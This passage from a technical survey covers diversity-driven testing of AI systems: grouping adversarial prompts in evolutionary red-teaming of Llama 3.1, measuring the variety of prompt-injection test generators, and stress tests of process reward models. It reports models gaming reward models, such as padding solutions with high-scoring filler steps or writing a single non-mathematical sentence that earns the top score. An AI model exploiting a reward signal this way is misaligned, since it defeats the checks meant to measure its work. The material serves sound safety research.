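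Each run measured coverage in the spaces it had learned, so these scores do not show which setting found the most varied behaviour. Cazenille also rescaled the learned coordinates so that solutions spread evenly over each axis. This raised coverage from 39% to 61% with four grids that shared their solutions, partly because rescaling moves solutions into empty cells without changing what they do.

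Using an ensemble of autoencoders doesn't identify which differences matter. If recording brightness reduces every autoencoder's reconstruction error more than recording contact does, nine autoencoders may all leave out contact. The term for spread rewards any kind of difference, so it might lead one of them to record contact, or just another property of the background. Cazenille used the method to find walking controllers. To search for failures, a tester could keep the grids and change the fitness function, but would then have to remove duplicates of failures that appear in more than one grid before counting them.

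### Letting a user choose between groups

HOLMES, the method of Etcheverry and colleagues, adds descriptor spaces only when needed. It starts with one autoencoder for all patterns. When the reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES freezes this autoencoder, divides its patterns into two groups with K-means, and trains a new autoencoder for each group, which can reuse features from its parent. After 11 splits, the tree has 23 autoencoders, 12 of them at the ends of branches. At each search step, HOLMES picks one of these 12 groups and looks for new patterns in its space.

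A user can influence that choice. After each split, the user looks at examples from the groups and scores each group, and the search visits higher-scoring groups more often. The experiments needed 11 rounds of about six scores each, roughly 66 in total, far fewer than the judgements in the similarity studies. Here too, a classifier simulated the user, by counting the patterns of a preferred type in each group.

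A search with one autoencoder found a wide variety of compact, self-contained patterns but few kinds of the spreading stripes and spirals known as Turing-like patterns. The autoencoder's features changed little after the first 200 patterns. Without guidance, HOLMES found a wider variety of both types than random exploration did. Guidance from a simulated user increased the variety of whichever type that user preferred.

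Etcheverry and colleagues looked for interesting patterns, not failures. For testing, an engineer could score groups of runs by how serious or puzzling their failures look, which takes less work than comparing triples. But once HOLMES draws a boundary between two groups, it never moves it. A new kind of failure therefore goes into whichever existing group its descriptor falls in, which may be a low-scoring group full of harmless runs. If the probability of choosing a group is proportional to e^score, the search visits a group with a score of 5 about 148 times as often as one with a score of 0. Reserving a fixed share of runs for groups chosen at random would keep the search sampling low-scoring groups.

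### Withholding a known failure as a check

A tester can measure whether a relevance signal hides unknown failures by withholding a known kind of failure from it. Suppose a driving system has four known kinds of failure. The tester removes one kind from the examples, judgements or scores behind the signal, then runs the search ten times with the signal and ten times without it, using the same number of tests each time. If the unguided search finds the withheld kind in eight runs and the guided search finds it in three, the signal is steering the search away from failures it does not cover. Repeating this for each of the four kinds shows whether the result depends on one unusual failure.

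The check is itself biased, because somebody has already found all four kinds of failure. Failures that nobody has found may be rarer or lie further from the known ones, so a signal that passes the check could still hide them. It is therefore sensible to split the testing budget between a guided and an unguided search even when the signal passes.

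## Text embeddings as descriptors of adversarial prompts

A grid of named categories, such as the one in Rainbow Teaming, has no cell for a kind of prompt that nobody listed. A search doesn't need such a list if a trained language model estimates how similar two prompts are. Shelar and Desell try this in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, where the search sorts prompts into groups of similar text, called species, and uses them to choose parents. Usually both parents come from one randomly chosen group. A group that goes seven generations without improving stops supplying parents, which makes it harder for a single successful family of prompts to take over the search.

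The system under test is Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and another copy writes the new prompts. Fitness is the score that OpenAI's moderation model gives the response for one category of harm, reduced by 15% if the response is a refusal.

### Two measures of how alike prompts are

Embedding distance relies on MiniLM, a small network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. It turns each prompt into a vector e of 384 numbers, scaled to length 1. The distance between prompts p and q is

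d(p, q) = (1 − e_p · e_q) / 2,

where e_p · e_q is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. Shelar and Desell count two prompts as close if their distance is below about 0.10, which means a cosine above 0.8. Unlike AURORA's autoencoder, MiniLM stays the same throughout the search, so distances from different runs are on the same scale.

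Entailment distance relies on an inference model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If P(p → q) is the model's score for "p implies q", the distance is

d(p, q) = 1 − ½ · [P(p → q) + P(q → p)].

Two prompts are close only if each implies the other. "Bake a chocolate cake" implies "bake a cake", but the second does not imply the first. If the two directions scored 0.95 and 0.15, the distance between the prompts would be 0.45. For a distance of 0.10 or less, both scores must be at least 0.8.

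Entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false, but most prompts are requests, so it is unclear what entailment scores mean for them. Earlier researchers had used entailment to group responses. Entailment distance also gives prompts no coordinates, so there is no behaviour space to divide into cells when calculating coverage. It takes more computation too, since comparing all pairs among 2,000 prompts in both directions requires about 4 million passes through the inference model, whereas MiniLM processes each prompt once. The difference hardly mattered at this scale, because the runs took 18 to 22 hours with either measure.

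### Leaders and chains

Shelar and Desell combined each measure with two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, the fittest member of a group is its leader, and a new prompt joins the group of the nearest leader if the distance is below the threshold. If an ungrouped prompt is nearer, the two start a new group. The chain rule, a version of the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, links prompts that are close to each other and puts everything connected by links into one group. A prompt can extend a chain only if a configurable minimum number of prompts, including itself, are within the threshold distance of it.

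Take three harmless prompts:

- A asks how to bake bread.
- B asks how to bake bread and brew beer with the same yeast.
- C asks how to brew beer.

Suppose that B is 0.09 from both A and C, while A and C are 0.30 apart. The chain rule puts all three in one group if one close neighbour is enough to extend a chain, even though the distance between A and C is three times the threshold of 0.10. Under the leader rule, the groups depend on fitness. If A is the fittest, B joins A's group and C stays out, but if B is the fittest, both A and C join B's group.

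The leader rule can therefore also group unlike prompts, but it limits how far apart they can be. If two members are each 0.10 from their leader in embedding distance, they can be at most 0.36 apart, rather than 0.20, because embedding distance grows with the square of the straight-line distance between the vectors. A chain has no such limit, since a fourth prompt can attach to C and a fifth to the fourth.

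### Sorting 3,139 prompts

Before running the search, Shelar and Desell applied all four combinations to 3,139 different prompts from earlier runs. They judged each prompt's topic by tracing it back to its starting prompt and by comparing it with the starting prompts using a different embedding model, MPNet. They also reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.10.

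| Measure | Rule | Groups | Prompts left ungrouped | Largest group, as a share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment | Leader | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment | Chain | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

With entailment distance, the chain rule put almost every grouped prompt into one group of mixed topics. A few links between topics are enough to join them. This happened even though only 0.26% of pairs were close by entailment, compared with 0.49% by embedding, and even though the chain rule was stricter with entailment, requiring a prompt to have four close neighbours to extend a chain, instead of one.

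Embedding distance avoided this result only because the threshold was low:

| Threshold for embedding distance | Share of pairs that are close | Leader rule: groups (largest) | Chain rule: groups (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 325 (4%) | 237 (9%) |
| 0.10 | 0.49% | 356 (6%) | 167 (14%) |
| 0.15 | 1.05% | 333 (7%) | 83 (54%) |
| 0.20 | 1.77% | 265 (8%) | 20 (96%) |
| 0.30 | 5.28% | 123 (10%) | 1 (100%) |

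With chains, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the number of groups from 167 to 20, and one of those 20 held nearly all the prompts. The groups changed far more gradually under the leader rule. A tester who uses chains therefore has to set the threshold on a sample of prompts and check the size of the largest group. With entailment distance, even the lowest threshold tried, 0.05, left at least 83% of the grouped prompts in one group.

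### Groups, fitness and variety during the search

Shelar and Desell then ran the search ten times with each combination, using 2,000 evaluations per run and the same 50 starting prompts. They also ran a version without groups. The table gives medians at the end of the runs.

| Measure | Rule | Groups | Largest group, as a share of grouped prompts | Average fitness of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
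| Embedding | Leader | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Chain | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Leader | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Chain | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No groups | – | – | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule had higher medians with both measures, but ten runs were too few to establish an advantage. Shelar and Desell estimate the difference between the rules at 0.05 with embedding distance (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with entailment distance (95% interval −0.004 to 0.32). The rules differed in more than grouping, because the leader rule limited each group to 25 members and barred the rest from becoming parents, while the chain rule had no such limit.

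The 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on in every configuration, and neither rule consistently slowed this. Part of the reason may be that the researchers picked the 50 by fitness alone, regardless of group, so a single group could supply many of them. MAP-Elites, by contrast, keeps one test per cell.

The number of groups was also a poor measure of search quality. Chains of entailment produced a median of two groups and still tied for the highest fitness, but their best prompts covered fewer topics. With chains of entailment, 70 ungrouped prompts had a fitness above 0.9. They covered seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting prompt. With chains of embeddings, 21 groups exceeded 0.9 and covered 20 topics. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a group of near-copies counts once, while each ungrouped prompt counts separately.

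### Rewording that counts as variety

A search rewarded for embedding distance can increase that distance without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails or web pages. One test generator it studies is RL-Hammer, whose developers had tried rewarding it for low word overlap and for embedding distance. According to the paper, they found that RL-Hammer earned these rewards by changing capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy. Names and account numbers can also dominate the similarity between whole texts.

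He and colleagues therefore compare descriptions of strategies instead of the texts themselves:

1. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful test, leaving out details of the task.
2. An algorithm embeds the descriptions and finds a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. For a test from a separate, unseen collection, the algorithm picks the components that best reproduce its description. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the test, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1.

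If a generator keeps finding new strategies, its components should explain the unseen tests increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score on this measure levelled off at about 0.20 with one system under test and 0.35 with another. The score for PISmith, a generator rewarded for less predictable wording, stopped improving or declined after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE's own generator, which is rewarded for successful tests that its earlier strategies do not explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

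This score also reflects more than coverage. PISmith's score fell as its collection grew, which could not happen with a pure measure of coverage, because a growing collection cannot lose a strategy. He et al. suggest that frequently repeated strategies crowd out rarer ones when the algorithm fits the components. All the unseen tests also came from one family, so strategies outside it did not count. PIPETTE's generator had also trained on a score of the same type.

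A more independent check was to train models to resist each collection of tests and then attack them with three new methods. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith had succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's tests, the most effective new method succeeded on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's tests gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of four such comparisons, and PIPETTE's gave the best in all four. However, the collections also differed in size. Each evaluation used only 40 tasks, so one task accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

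Rewarding embedding distance can still help. In the red-teaming study with 154 named cells, Wang and colleagues included a training method that rewards variety only in the embeddings. Its prompts filled 74% to 80% of the cells, compared with 58% to 68% for a method with no reward for variety. Their own method filled nearly all of them, but they had trained it on those cells.

### The effect of length

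Embedding distance also depends on how long the prompts are. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model in three runs to write adversarial prompts and measured how much of its original variety remained:

retention = average distance after training / average distance before training,

where the averages cover pairs of prompts written for the same harmful request. Final retention was between 0.61 and 0.63, which suggests a loss of nearly 40%.

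Training also made the prompts longer, by 16% in one run and about 100% in the other two. Even before training, the longest third of pairs had an average distance of about 0.20, compared with about 0.25 for the shortest third. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, retention rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. Length therefore accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent loss, but this is only an estimate because the group of longest prompts had no upper length limit and still mixed different lengths.

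Counting near-duplicates can miss prompts that share a template, because paraphrases of one template can fall below the similarity cutoff. Tava set the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.95 and found a final near-duplicate share of only 13% to 21%, but this low share does not show that the templates differ.

### Counting coverage in the taxonomy that produced the tests

Named categories avoid the problems of embedding distance, but they can make a coverage figure circular. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) generates tests for prompt injection from a taxonomy of 34 techniques, divided into 132 finer ones. It asks a language model to write a test for each finer technique, then counts how many techniques in the same taxonomy produced at least one success. A generator that requests a test for every technique might score well only because its tests carry the right labels.

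Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful test to check whether it used the technique its generator had requested. The runs were given only the test's text, not the generator's identity or the requested technique. A label usually counted if at least two runs agreed. Among AutoPI's successes from the first pass through the taxonomy, 73% were labelled with the finer technique that AutoPI had requested, and 78% with the broader one. Classifying tests by the requested technique, as Rainbow Teaming does, would have put about a quarter of these tests under the wrong finer technique.

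They also compared equal numbers of successful tests from each generator, because a larger collection tends to cover more techniques. They masked the goal of each test before embedding it, and measured variety with two encoders that do not use the taxonomy. PIMiner and CtH are existing generators trained to succeed as often as possible.

| Generator | Techniques among all successes | Techniques among 98 successes | Average distance, encoder 1 | Average distance, encoder 2 |
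|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 0.48–0.50 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 0.48–0.50 |

When the two were compared at equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. Tests that mix techniques also raise the count, even if the tests don't differ from each other. Eight identical tests with five labels each would cover five techniques. On a smaller benchmark, eight successes from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average, compared with 8.8 for AutoPI, because each PIMiner test had about five labels and each AutoPI test had fewer than two.

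These checks deal with wrong labels and unequal numbers, but not with the choice of taxonomy. The count still favours the generator that targeted the taxonomy's distinctions, as it did on DeepHyperion's map. Wang and colleagues' relabelling has the same limit, because it kept the original list of styles.

### Rankings that depend on the encoder

The two encoders ranked the same tests differently. With encoder 1, which was instructed to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and not its topic, AutoPI was slightly ahead of PIMiner, and CtH was far behind. With encoder 2, which had no instructions, PIMiner led and CtH was about level with AutoPI. Both the encoders and the instructions differed, so either could be the cause.

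Damianakis and Psounis found a similar change with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. It is calculated from the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ of the table of cosines between k tests, after dividing the table by k:

Vendi score = exp(−[λ₁ · ln λ₁ + … + λₖ · ln λₖ]).

Two identical tests score 1, two with perpendicular embeddings score 2, and two whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. For the 98 tests, AutoPI and PIMiner both scored 9.7 with encoder 1. With encoder 2, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI scored at most 11.8.

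Part of the ranking stayed the same when the encoder changed. When the researchers left out scenarios in which a standard template already succeeded, AutoPI had the highest distance and Vendi score with both encoders. A tester can be more confident in a lead that appears with more than one encoder, although two encoders may share a weakness, such as sensitivity to length.

Diversity scores also depend on what the tester embeds. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report an attack diversity of 0.20 and a style diversity of 0.50 for the same set of prompt injections. An "embedding diversity" figure therefore means little unless the researchers also name the encoder and describe what they embedded.

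### Similar prompts can cause different responses

All these measures compare prompts or descriptions of prompts, not responses. Shelar and Desell point out that the distance between prompts does not establish whether the system under test behaves differently. "Summarise this report and include the names" and "Summarise this report and leave out the names" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close, but a correct response to one is a wrong response to the other. Conversely, a request in formal English and the same request in slang may have distant embeddings but lead to the same refusal.

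MiniLM was not trained to predict how Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct responds, and another system might respond differently to the same two prompts. Even one model can give different responses to the same prompt, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

An earlier version of Shelar and Desell's search also used features of the responses. They removed these to isolate the effect of the prompt text. They note that response features are closer to what the search is meant to find, but depend on the system under test and the moderation model. For future work, they propose rewarding variety in behaviour as well as fitness.

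A tester can check whether groups of prompts correspond to groups of responses by sending each prompt several times, embedding the responses and comparing three average distances:

| Responses compared | Groups reflect behaviour | Groups reflect only wording |
|---|---|---|
| To the same prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| To different prompts in the same group | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| To prompts in different groups | 0.40 | 0.40 |

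The numbers are invented. In the middle column, changing the prompt within a group hardly changes the response, so one prompt can represent its group. In the right-hand column, responses to prompts in the same group differ almost as much as responses from separate groups, so keeping only one prompt per group would miss failures. The result may depend on the encoder used for the responses, so the check is worth repeating with a second one.

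## What archive coverage proves in stress tests of reward models

An archive with a test in every cell may still miss the worst failures if one test cannot represent all the others that belong in its cell. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) worked out what coverage can prove about the failures that remain after a repair. They tested process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, either in addition to its final answer or instead of it.

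*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a step's score is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is valid, given the problem and the earlier steps. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate solutions and to train other models. Both uses need one score for the whole solution, often the mean or the minimum of the step scores. Shihab and Afrin treat the choice of how to combine the step scores as part of the system under test, because it can change which of two solutions scores higher.

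### Searching for wrong solutions with higher scores

Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. Each test edits a correct solution so that its final answer becomes wrong, and a program checks both answers. The fitness is the exploit gain:

gain = max(0, score of the edited solution − score of the original).

If the original scores 0.60 and the wrong version scores 0.75, the gain is 0.15. Any gain above zero counts as an exploit, since the reward model scores the wrong version higher than the original.

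The descriptor's two hand-designed axes are the type of edit (such as adding text or changing a number) and its size. Each axis has five values, making 25 cells. MAP-Elites tried 45 edits for each problem under each way of scoring. The table also includes a run on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The last two columns refer to mean scoring.

| Reward model and problems | Exploits, mean scoring | Exploits, minimum scoring | Cells with an exploit | Largest gain |
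|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 40% | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 32% | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-PRM, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 100% | 0.005 |

The 44 exploits came from only 18 of the 107 GSM8K problems, and just three problems had a gain above 0.2.

Most of the successful edits added steps that scored well. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r̄, and an edit adds m steps with a mean score of ū, the overall mean changes by

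m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.3. Adding four steps that score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.85, but the minimum stays at 0.3. The added text does not have to be persuasive. In a control experiment with plainer edits, all 47 exploits came from the edits that added neutral filler.

Other studies also found mean or summed scores easier to exploit. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical questions using rewards from a process reward model. Rewarding the mean step score drove the reward towards its maximum while accuracy fell. Rewarding the minimum step score raised one model's average accuracy from 63.5% to 74.0%. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes similar exploits when training sums the step scores.

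Minimum scoring is a partial defence. On MATH-500 it still allowed 19 exploits, though the largest gain was only 0.020. An edit can also raise the minimum by rewriting the weakest step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximise the minimum score from the same Qwen reward model. The language model ended up writing a single introductory sentence with no mathematics, which received the top score of 1, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

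### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Visited coverage is ordinary coverage, the share of cells that hold a valid test.
- Exploited coverage is failure coverage, with an exploit as the failure.
- Repaired coverage is the share of cells for which somebody has shown, after retraining, that no possible test in the cell has a gain above a stated limit.

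Exploited coverage does not measure how severe the exploits are. On the same problems, it was 100% for the RLHFlow model and 40% for the Qwen model, although the largest gain was nearly 60 times as large on the Qwen model. Coverage of 0% can also result from an error. When Shihab and Afrin tried a third reward model, their program failed to read the model's scores and returned zero for every step. The search therefore recorded no exploits, which would have looked like perfect robustness if they had not excluded the run.

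Repaired coverage is the hardest to establish because it concerns every test that could fall in a cell, including those nobody has tried. Neither training on one exploit from a cell nor a new search that finds nothing shows that the cell is repaired. After one repair, a new search on MATH-500 found no exploits, compared with 41 before. That is encouraging, but if one in 1,000 possible edits in a cell were an exploit, 45 edits drawn at random would include no exploits 96% of the time.

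Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong the evidence is when a safety benchmark with 520 prompts draws no harmful responses. This result lowers the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but lowers the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore good evidence only against common failures.

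### Bounds on the average but not on the worst cell

Call the largest gain that any test in a cell can achieve the severity of that cell. Suppose a repair has brought a share ρ of the cells down to a severity of at most ε, and the severity of the remaining cells is at most U. Since retraining can make an unrepaired cell worse, U has to include any such increase. Shihab and Afrin prove that

- the share of cells with a severity above ε is at most 1 − ρ;
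- the average severity is at most ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U;
- the worst severity is at most the larger of ε and U.

If 90 of 100 cells are repaired with ε = 0.02, at most ten cells have a severity above 0.02. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so U can be set to 1 if nothing is known about the other ten cells. The average severity is then at most 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.118, though the worst severity could still be 1.

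This average weights every cell equally, which may not match how often each kind of edit occurs in use. If 60% of real attacks fell in the ten unrepaired cells, the bound on the average would rise to 0.4 · 0.02 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.608.

Repairing 90% of the cells may not lower the worst-case severity at all. Suppose every cell has a severity of 0.8, and a repair reduces all but one of them to zero and leaves the last unchanged. The worst severity is still 0.8, whether there are ten cells or a million. The share of repaired cells alone therefore cannot guarantee a lower worst case unless it is 100%.

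Even a weaker claim, about the probability of missing a severe cell, assumes that cells are chosen at random. If one of 100 cells is severe and somebody repairs 90 at random, the severe cell has a 10% chance of being left out. But a search reaches some cells more easily than others, and the severe cell may be one it rarely reaches.

### A field of 576 cells

To see how the worst case falls in practice, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial 24-by-24 grid and gave each cell a known severity. The grid had a few smooth peaks of high severity, with a maximum of 1, and most other cells were mild. MAP-Elites explored the grid by moving one cell at a time. At several points in the search, the researchers simulated a successful repair by setting the severity of every cell in the archive to 0.0167 and leaving the other cells unchanged.

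| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst severity left | Worst severity if it fell in proportion to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 55% and 82% coverage, the search added about 155 cells without lowering the worst severity. At 96%, the average severity was at most 0.041, but the worst cell still had a severity of 0.62. At 99.8%, only one cell was left, and its severity of 0.15 was about nine times that of a repaired cell.

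The experiment shows how far the worst case can lag behind coverage, even on a smooth landscape that a search explores almost completely. A tester working with a real model would not know how severe the cells that were left are. The experiment cannot show that retraining a real model would repair cells, because the researchers assigned the repaired value themselves. A different arrangement of peaks would also give different numbers.

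### A bound based on distance

To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how far any possible test can be from one that somebody has checked, and how quickly the gain can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin combine the two in one bound:

worst gain ≤ ε + L · r.

The audit error ε is the largest gain among the tests checked after the repair. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance between two tests. The covering radius r is the largest distance from any possible test to the nearest checked one.

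The bound holds because any unchecked test lies within r of a checked test, whose gain is at most ε, and moving from the checked test to the unchecked one can add at most L · r to the gain. If the audit can only estimate gains to within an error ν, the bound grows by ν.

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each test completely, with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.5:

| Positions of the checked tests | r | Bound on the worst gain |
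|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Four well-spread tests give a much better bound than five that are close together. Adding more tests between 0.10 and 0.18 would not improve the bound in the last row, because the largest gap would stay the same.

The idea is older than its use on reward models. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) derives guarantees for neural networks from a Lipschitz constant and a fine grid of tested inputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the covering radius "dispersion" and notes that it is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative.

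Adding dimensions raises the bound for the same reason that it makes cells coarser. For 10,000 tests in a 20-dimensional box with sides of length 1, r is at least 0.72, so the bound is at least 0.38 with the values of ε and L from the table.

### Distances between complete tests

Shihab and Afrin also put measurements from the Qwen model into the formula. They defined the distance between two cells as 1 if the types of edit differ, plus 0.25 for each step of difference in size. They assumed a repair would reach ε = 0.02 and used the largest rate of change they observed, L = 0.46. Checking 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells left r at 1, so the result was 0.02 + 0.46 · 1 = 0.48 each time. Checking all 25 cells brought r to zero and the result to 0.02.

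They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee. One reason is that r = 0 means only that somebody has checked every combination of type and size, and two edits of the same type and size can still differ in wording or apply to different problems.

Suppose two tests in one cell have gains of 0.01 and 0.29. The distance between their labels is zero, so the bound would require their gains to be equal. They differ by 0.28, so no value of L satisfies the bound and the theorem does not apply. This probably happened in the study, because only 18 of the 107 problems had any exploit, so edits with the same label must often have succeeded on one problem and failed on another. For the theorem to apply, the distance has to account for everything that affects the gain, including the problem and the exact text.

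A descriptor can replace the complete test only if tests with similar descriptor values also have similar gains. A small extension of the theorem shows the cost when this is only roughly true. If the gains of any two tests differ by at most L times the distance between their descriptors, plus an allowance δ, then

worst gain ≤ ε + L · r + δ.

In the example above, δ is at least 0.28, so the bound cannot fall below 0.30 even if r is zero.

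With a hand-designed descriptor, a tester can reduce δ by adding axes for whatever else affects the outcome, but each new axis makes it harder to keep r small. A learned descriptor can have a large δ with nothing to reveal it, for example if its encoder omits whether a gripper touched an object. The arbitrary scale of a latent space doesn't affect this bound, since doubling all distances doubles r and halves L. But the encoder has to stay fixed, and r has to be measured over all possible tests, not just those the search has found.

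A region built from known examples can miss most new ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) recorded how a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B internally represented 9,900 toxic texts, then drew a tight box around those representations. The box contained only 23% of 100 new toxic texts, and using several smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most. A looser statistical description captured up to 97%, so the result depends on how the region is drawn. Still, a covering radius calculated only over the region that known failures occupy could be far too small.

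### The difficulty of finding L

The value of 0.46 for the Qwen model is the steepest change among the pairs that Shihab and Afrin compared. An untested pair could be steeper, so 0.46 is a lower bound on the true L, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

This is harder for text, because the usual definition of a Lipschitz constant assumes inputs made of continuous numbers (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). One alternative is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used it to prove robustness guarantees for convolutional text classifiers, which are simpler than today's language models. On a set of news articles, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8% of the texts after any one-character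 change, and for 13.9% after any two. Edits in a reward-model test can be much larger, such as adding whole sentences.

For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, provable upper bounds on L can be too large to use. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a transformer with 145 million parameters while tracking such a bound. When the model matched the accuracy of an ordinary transformer, the bound was 10^264. Since a gain can never exceed 1, a bound that large gives no information. The true value of L may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is intractable for large networks.

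The true constant L may also be large. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models are brittle under small changes that preserve a text's meaning. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested were steadier when only the style changed. But when the researchers changed the numbers in a question and left the solution alone, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average. The drop was correct, because the solution no longer fitted the question. A good reward model must sometimes change its score sharply when only a few characters change, so a distance that counts characters will give a large L even for a model that works well.

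### Whether a varied archive makes a better repair

An archive might still be useful as training data. To test this, Shihab and Afrin split the GSM8K problems into 53 for finding exploits and 54 for evaluation. They retrained the Qwen model to score each original solution above its edited version, while keeping its scores on ordinary solutions nearly unchanged. Then they searched again on the evaluation problems, using mean scoring.

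Separate repeats of the repair used exploits found by random edits, exploits found by checking all 25 cells, and only the strongest exploits. A further control used ordinary solutions instead of exploits.

| Source of the training exploits | Evaluation problems with an exploit | Average gain per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 8 of 54 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 | 0.006–0.009 |
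| Random edits | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Check of all 25 cells | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest exploits only | 2 | about 0.005 |
| No exploits | 8 | 0.021 |

Retraining on exploits worked whatever their source, and those from the archive had no advantage. Shihab and Afrin attribute the improvement to adversarial training, meaning training on inputs designed to fool the model, rather than to the archive's diversity. Adversarial training does not require an archive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, trains a second model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model will accept.

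The comparison was not a strong test of diversity, because all 20 exploits from the archive used the same type of edit. Variety might help more on a model with several unrelated weaknesses. The grid was also small enough that 45 edits per problem covered every cell. On the evaluation problems, this full check found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for both MAP-Elites and random edits. A full check would be impossible in a space with millions of cells.

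After retraining on the archive, the models ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but their scores became less accurate as probabilities. The largest gain fell from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, so a new search could still find serious exploits. None of the 25 cells had a proven limit on its severity, so coverage after the repair was 0% under the strict definition.

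## Generated test suites for AI agents and the defects they miss

Developers of AI agents often keep one suite of tests and rerun it whenever they change the agent's instructions or tools, whereas Shihab and Afrin searched for new exploits after each repair of a reward model. Many developers have a language model generate the suite from the agent's specification, because the specification can change every week. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav treats such a suite as an archive organised by descriptors and measures whether it detects defects planted in the agent.

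### Ninety tests and seven planted defects

The agent serves airline customers in the benchmark τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy while it reads and changes a database through tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. The airline part has 50 hand-written tasks, and most checks compare the final database with the expected one.

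The generator extracted 30 requirements from the specification and wrote three tests for each: a routine request, an edge case, and an adversarial but harmless request. These 90 tests filled every cell of the grid of requirements by request type, so coverage was 100%. Each test also has one of eight customer personas, which are a further descriptor but not a full axis, because crossing them with every requirement and request type would have required 720 tests. A program checks the final database for 61 of the 90 tests, and a language model judges the others from the transcript.

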